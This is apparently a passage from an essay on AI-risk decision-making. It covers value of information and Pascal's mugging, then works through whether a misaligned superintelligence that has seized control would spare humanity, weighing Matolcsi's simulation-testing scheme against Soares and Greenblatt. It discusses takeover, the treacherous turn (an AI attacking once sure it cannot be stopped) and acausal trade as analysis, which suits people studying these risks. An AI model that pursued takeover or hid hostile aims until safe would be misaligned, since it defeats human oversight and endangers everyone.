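Suppose you think the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, which averages about 10%. With the original numbers, going ahead has an expected loss of about 100 units and waiting has one of 70.25. If a short research programme could show which figure is right, you would go ahead at 0.1% and wait at 20%. That would lower the expected loss from 70.25 units to 60.5, so the programme is worth up to 9.75 units.

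New evidence is useful here only if it might change your decision. You would wait at either 10% or 20%, so learning which is right would not help you make this decision. The 2023 collaboration suggests that answering even good questions about the next few years may change people's views only slightly. A delay is not very useful if everyone goes on disagreeing. It will be more useful if the government decides beforehand which experiments to fund and what result would end or extend the delay.

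MIRI uses similar reasoning to defend early work on AI safety. If the problem turns out to be easy, people lose very little by starting early, and if it is hard but solvable, they lose a great deal by starting late. This argument is convincing for research, which takes few resources compared with what is at stake. It is much less convincing for a long halt to AI development, which would require large sacrifices even if the problem turned out to be easy.

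Whoever makes the decision should also know which parts of the argument they don't understand. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers record these gaps and whether each one matters, and that others test whether the decision-makers can explain, challenge and revise the reasoning. The researchers devised such tests but didn't try them on real decision-makers. Even so, a minister who can't say what would change her mind about a safety argument is relying on the people who wrote it. She may have good reason to trust them, but then her confidence in the argument should depend on how trustworthy they are.

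### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Multiplying a probability by what is at stake can go badly wrong when the stakes have no limit. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, a mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him something far more valuable tomorrow. Pascal is almost certain that the mugger is lying, so the mugger keeps raising his offer until even a one in a quadrillion chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet seem worthwhile.

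A fundraiser could do the same with AI. If a superintelligence might decide the fate of 10⁴⁰ future people, a donation with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of saving them all is "worth" ten billion lives. Someone who wants to rush ahead could use the same calculation by claiming that a day's delay has a tiny chance of losing those 10⁴⁰ lives.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the worry about AI isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That is largely right. Even the sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 800, and nobody would board an aeroplane with those odds of crashing. But a decision should depend on how much it would change the risk. An international treaty might lower the risk by a whole percentage point, while a single donation might lower it by a trillionth of one. A donor who defends the gift by multiplying that trillionth by 10⁴⁰ lives is close to accepting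 the reasoning in Pascal's mugging, where a huge payoff is used to justify acting on a minuscule probability.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that if we can't rule out tiny risks, we should be afraid to drop a pencil. They answer that nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The same answer works against the fundraiser. Without an explanation of how the donation would help, a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that it saves everyone is no more credible than a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that it does the opposite.

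As another defence, Karnofsky's cluster thinker limits how much any poorly supported argument can affect the decision, however large the promised payoff. The limit has to depend on how good the support is, not only on how small the probability is. Ord and colleagues put the chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth at about one in a billion per year, and governments still spend large sums on studying the danger. This spending is reasonable despite the small probability, because astronomers can explain how an asteroid would hit us, find the ones that might, and calculate their paths.

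## A worked case: would an indifferent superintelligence spare humanity?

Some people hope that a misaligned superintelligence might leave humanity alive even if it had taken over the world and had no concern for people. They argue that sparing us would use only a minute share of its resources, and that somebody might reward it for doing so. The AI could be inside a simulation whose makers want to see how it treats us, or it could trade with others who care about us. An AI that spared us for these reasons would be reasoning much like the victim in Pascal's mugging, who acts on a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

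Like the argument from instrumental convergence, this argument is meant to apply to an AI with nearly any final goal, but it concludes that the AI would have a reason to spare humanity. It is also easy to express as a calculation, which makes it a good case for trying out the whole procedure.

### From a forum post to a plan

The idea is older than the present debate. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces it to a message that Rolf Nelson posted on an online forum in 2007, and to a brief passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which uses the name "anthropic capture". Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, even wrote to the AI directly, telling it that exterminating humanity was not in its interest. In 2022 Soares published an essay against several versions of the idea. Matolcsi thought Soares had refuted only the weak ones,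 and he proposed a stronger one:

1. Some civilisation like ours succeeds in building an aligned superintelligence and spreads through a large part of the universe.
2. It uses a small share of its resources to simulate many civilisations on the verge of building AI. The simulations are so good that a young AI can't tell them from reality.
3. When a misaligned AI takes over in one of them, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it must leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years and rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
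4. An AI that passes gets ten real planets. An AI that fails gets, at best, a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over in the real world can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to behave as if it were. Once it has rewritten its code, it can go on to conquer the rest of the universe. By the time it concludes that its world is real, it can no longer bring itself to harm us.

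### What would count as being spared

Matolcsi's test requires living people on a habitable Earth. Other outcomes that people call survival are much worse. Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, points out that an AI with only a slight reason to keep us alive might boil the oceans and put everyone in shelters. It might scan people's brains and run the copies on a computer, which he thinks could take about a trillionth of its resources, compared with less than a billionth for preserving the Earth. Or it might store the scans without running them, in case someone later wanted to buy them. A defender therefore needs to show more than that the AI would keep the scans, since it could do so without anyone going on living.

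The claim also covers only what happens after the takeover. Matolcsi accepts that an AI in a hurry might attack the United States with nuclear weapons if that made its victory more likely. The claim also assumes that the AI is truly indifferent. An AI that was slightly kind, or that discovered moral truths and obeyed them, might well spare us, but for reasons outside this argument.

### Five premises and a sum

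With the claim fixed, the argument needs these premises:

1. Sparing humanity would cost the AI a tiny share of its resources.
2. The AI would give some weight to the possibility that it is being tested.
3. The testers would reward it for sparing humans.
4. It would care about that reward.
5. No other testers would cancel the reward by wanting the opposite.

Suppose the AI sees a one in a million chance that it is being tested and would be rewarded for sparing us. The reward is worth 1% of everything it could otherwise have, and sparing us means giving up one billionth of that total. These numbers are invented. The expected reward is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, which is ten times the loss, so the AI does better by sparing us. This holds as long as the chance of a test is above one in ten million.

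| Reward | Cost of sparing us | Chance of a test above which sparing us pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of resources | One billionth | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% of resources | One hundred-millionth | 1 in a million |
| Ten planets | One planet | About 1 in 10 |

The last row is Matolcsi's own offer, which the AI would accept only if it saw a much higher chance of being in a simulation than the first row requires. He thinks the AI would find that chance high enough, because the successful civilisation could run so many simulations that most AIs in this position would be in one.

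The arithmetic is sound, and critics of the argument seldom attack it. Their objections concern what goes into it.

### A small cost is not a reason

Having plenty of resources would not by itself give a superintelligence a reason to spare the Earth. People who think it would leave us alone often argue only that the solar system is huge, so it would have no need of the Earth. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth would lose it about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it.

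We probably couldn't earn our sunlight through trade, because an AI could do more with it than we could do for the AI in exchange. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky notes that this doesn't guarantee that the weaker side can earn enough to live on. Horses could still do useful work after the invention of the car, but often not enough to pay for their hay. The argument that an AI would spare us therefore has to rely on testers, or buyers from elsewhere.

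The figure for sunlight may also be too low. The Earth moves, so collectors that couldn't open and close as it passed would have to leave a gap all the way round its orbit. Given the Earth's size and distance from the Sun, that gap would let through about 1 part in 23,000 of the Sun's light, nearly 100,000 times the original figure. But this matters little to an AI with billions of galaxies within reach, because one star's light is a negligible part of its resources.

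Delay would probably matter more. Distant galaxies are moving away from us, so an AI that sets out later can reach fewer of them. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion. Matolcsi thinks the loss could be as much as one part in a hundred million if aliens are expanding towards us. With the invented reward and chance above, a loss that large would cancel out the AI's whole advantage from sparing us. Greenblatt expects the delay to be under a year and probably under a month.

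Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, mentions another reason an AI might not spare humanity. People who have built one superintelligence might build a second, and killing them could be easier than watching them. One commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

The first premise therefore holds up well for a patient AI that has already won. It is weaker if several AIs are racing for territory, because a lead of a few days might decide which one gets most of it. It also fails if the AI cares much more about this month than about the distant future.

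### Would the AI suspect a test?

Soares argued that an AI could tell the real world from any simulation that people could build today. Matolcsi agrees, but the simulators he has in mind would have the resources of many galaxies and could even interfere with the AI's thoughts. It is hard to see how a young AI could be 99.9999% sure that no such simulator was watching, and the invented calculation requires no more than that one-in-a-million doubt.

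Matolcsi mentions an exception. He wants the simulators to create only beings that will end up glad to exist. An incurably miserable AI could therefore conclude that no such simulators had made it and that it was free to kill us.

This premise conflicts with the treacherous turn, in which an AI attacks only once it is confident that nobody can stop it. Matolcsi's argument requires an AI that is never quite confident of that, even after it has defeated every army on Earth. Anyone who expects an AI to wait until it is sure of winning and then attack us is assuming that at some point it stops worrying about who might be watching.

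### Would anyone pay?

The testers must first succeed at alignment in their own world. In comments under his 2022 essay, Soares warned that a 20% chance of success, as we judge it, doesn't mean that 20% of the possible versions of our world succeed. He assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome of a chance event happens somewhere. If alignment is very hard, nearly all versions of our world might fail for the same reason. If success took 75 lucky coin flips, about one version in 4 × 10²² would succeed. Even if its people gave up everything they had, they would struggle to buy one star for all the others.

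Matolcsi found this far too pessimistic. A war could halt computer chip production, or a key researcher could fall ill, and either might change the result. He also thinks the testers needn't come from a recent version of our world, because any civilisation similar enough to think of his plan would do. Soares answered that civilisations less closely related to ours would have a great many failed worlds to help, and less reason to choose ours.

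Matolcsi proposed a bet that a panel of judges would decide, and they continued in private. Soares had also argued that the winners wouldn't know which AIs to reward, since most of the AIs they could imagine would never have existed. He dropped this objection when Matolcsi pointed out that the winners could look for real civilisations in their own region that were about to build a dangerous AI. Soares also conceded that the share of aliens who would help out of obligation rather than whim is not vanishingly small. He still expected our fate to be strange rather than pleasant. Another reader then said that Soares had been wrong to concede.

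Even a civilisation with the resources to run the tests might decide not to. Matolcsi promised to fund them himself if he lived to see such a future. The commenter Wei Dai doubted that the promise means anything, comparing it to a child's vow to spend his adult fortune on comic books, which he will ignore when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that he might keep such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money. That is plausible for someone like Matolcsi, and his plan needs only a few people like him. But the survivors would be giving up several planets to save one, long after the danger to their own friends had passed.

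### Would the AI care?

For this argument to work, an AI has to be willing to give up something certain for a reward from beings it has never seen. The last section recommended that people be wary of such trades, and an AI might be wary too. If it gave in to Matolcsi's simulators, it might also give in to anyone else who described a large enough reward, and soon have nothing left. An AI with a firm rule against such offers would keep its resources and kill us. The argument therefore depends on an AI that is open to this offer but sensible about others.

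The reply is that accepting this offer would require unusually little of the AI, and that the offer is unusually believable. Someone who simulates the Earth at the point when its people are building AI probably has some connection with the Earth, so the AI has reason to take kind simulators more seriously than a stranger who makes up a number.

Another of Soares's objections depends on what the AI wants. If it wants as many paperclips as possible across all of reality, the number of simulations makes no difference to it. It only has to consider whether the winners would make enough paperclips in exchange for our survival. This would be an acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. If the AI cares only about its own experiences, creating many copies of it and treating the disobedient ones badly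 is a threat, and Soares expects a sensible agent to ignore threats so that nobody has a reason to make them.

Matolcsi agrees about threats, so he offers even a disobedient AI a safe retirement. He also accepts that the number of simulations shouldn't sway an AI that reasons ideally about such trades. He includes the simulations because the first AI to take over might reason less ideally, as people do. That may be right, but the argument began with an AI that might want almost anything, and it now applies only to AIs that think about distant rewards in certain ways.

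A decent civilisation would also have to refuse to reward some goals, for example if the AI wanted to torture people on its ten planets.

### Rival testers

The sum so far has only one kind of tester. If others would give the same reward for the opposite behaviour, the AI has to subtract their chance:

expected gain = (chance of kind testers − chance of opposite testers) × reward − cost

If the chance of kind testers is one in a million, the expected gain from sparing humanity falls to zero when the chance of opposite testers reaches nine in ten million. If both chances are much larger, what the AI gives up by sparing humanity hardly matters, and its choice depends on which kind of tester is more likely.

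Soares asked why the simulators should reward kindness rather than the production of molecular corkscrews. The two demands need not conflict, because an AI could fill a distant galaxy with corkscrews and still leave the Earth alone. Only demands incompatible with our survival count against sparing us, and few beings would have a reason to want us dead for its own sake.

The AI's own future self is a more serious rival. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, suggested that an AI which had conquered the universe could also run simulations, and reward its younger self for ignoring ours. If misaligned AIs usually win, they have far more resources than we do. Matolcsi answered that the rewards would use up much more than the simulations. An AI would have to offer more than people who would give up many planets to save one, and it would gain only that one planet.

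Bushnaq thinks the result would resemble an ordinary bargain, in which the side with a small chance of winning a fight gets a similarly small share. If so, with a one in a million chance of winning, humanity would get about a millionth of the universe, which is much more than we need, though a one in a trillion chance wouldn't get us enough.

Other buyers might want humans, but not alive and free. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which fails if there could be many gods who want different things. Some aliens might prefer frozen human specimens to people who had spent a million years in shelters, and others might want a zoo. Stored scans of people would suit the widest range of buyers, so they might be the AI's safest choice. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people regard as about as bad as death.

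This fifth premise is the weakest because it compares the wishes and wealth of beings nobody has observed, and a small mistake in the comparison can reverse the answer. It is even weaker if "spared" means living freely on Earth, since that is only one of many things a buyer might want.

### Slight kindness

In addition to his arguments about tests and trade, Greenblatt thinks a misaligned AI might care about us a little, and that a little would be enough because sparing us would take so few of its resources. According to one reply to Soares, a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on goals they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well.

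A critic objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. If you would pay $5 for a peach and five cents for an apple, you spend all your fruit money on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. An AI that valued us less than what it could do with one more galaxy would likewise take the galaxy. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which you respect others who already exist. Hardly anyone would kill everybody on Earth to gain a galaxy, however much they could do with it.

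Humans care in this way, but an AI might not. Soares thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about us is almost as hard as fully aligning it. He adds that an AI with some fondness for humans might replace us with an improved version. This disagreement is about what training produces, so it is easier to investigate than what distant simulators want.

Greenblatt first put the chance that a small motive of either kind would exist and be enough to spare humanity at about 70%. In a later comment, he gave 35% for an AI that cares enough by itself and 75% for trade. But the 75% assumes that the AI cares about such trades and that nobody else offers more for a different outcome. These are the fourth and fifth premises, the two most doubtful in the argument, so the chance that trade would save us is lower than 75%.

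### What anyone could observe

Researchers can study how AIs respond to offers like the testers', even though nobody can look for the testers themselves. They could let a model choose between a small certain gain and a large reward promised by a stranger it can't check, then add a second stranger who wants the opposite. The fourth premise would look better if capable models weighed the two offers sensibly, and worse if they mostly ignored both. The result would be only weak evidence about a superintelligence, because today's models were trained on what people write about simulations and may repeat it.

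Surveys could show how many people would give up planets to rescue strangers in another world, which is relevant to the third premise, but nothing comparable would test the fifth.

### How a critic and a defender would fill in the numbers

The probabilities below are illustrations, and each is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The fifth premise covers anyone whose wishes conflict with our living freely on Earth.

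| | Critic | Someone in between | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The cost is tiny | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 2. The AI gives weight to a test | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| 3. Testers would reward sparing us | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 4. The AI cares about the reward | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| 5. No rivals cancel it | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| All five | 0.6% | 9.6% | 34% |
| Chance of being spared for another reason if the argument fails | 2% | 5% | 10% |
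| Chance that an indifferent AI spares us | 2.5% | 14% | 41% |

The person in the middle column would gain little by studying the cost more closely. Certainty about the cost would raise their probability that all five premises are true from 9.6% to 10.7%, while certainty that there were no rivals would raise it to 24%.

A range of about 5% to 35% seems reasonable for the last row. A figure below 5% is hard to justify because nobody knows enough about how such an AI would reason to be confident that it would ignore a precaution that takes very few resources. A figure above 35% would require confidence about rival testers, for which there is no evidence. The range applies only to an indifferent AI. Someone who accepted Greenblatt's 35% for an AI that cares enough by itself, and used 14% for the remaining cases, would get about 44% overall.

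These figures exclude people who die in the takeover itself. Greenblatt is among the more hopeful writers on this subject, but in his notes he still estimates about a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, with half of all people dying on average.

The disagreement between critic and defender may also have little effect on policy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an indifferent AI takes over. The critic would then put the chance that we all die at about 9.8%, and the defender at about 5.9%. In the earlier example, a government did better to make companies wait five years if this risk was above 4%, so both would choose to wait. The defender's figure also leaves out any loss from living under an AI's permanent control, though neither Matolcsi nor Greenblatt thinks there would be none.
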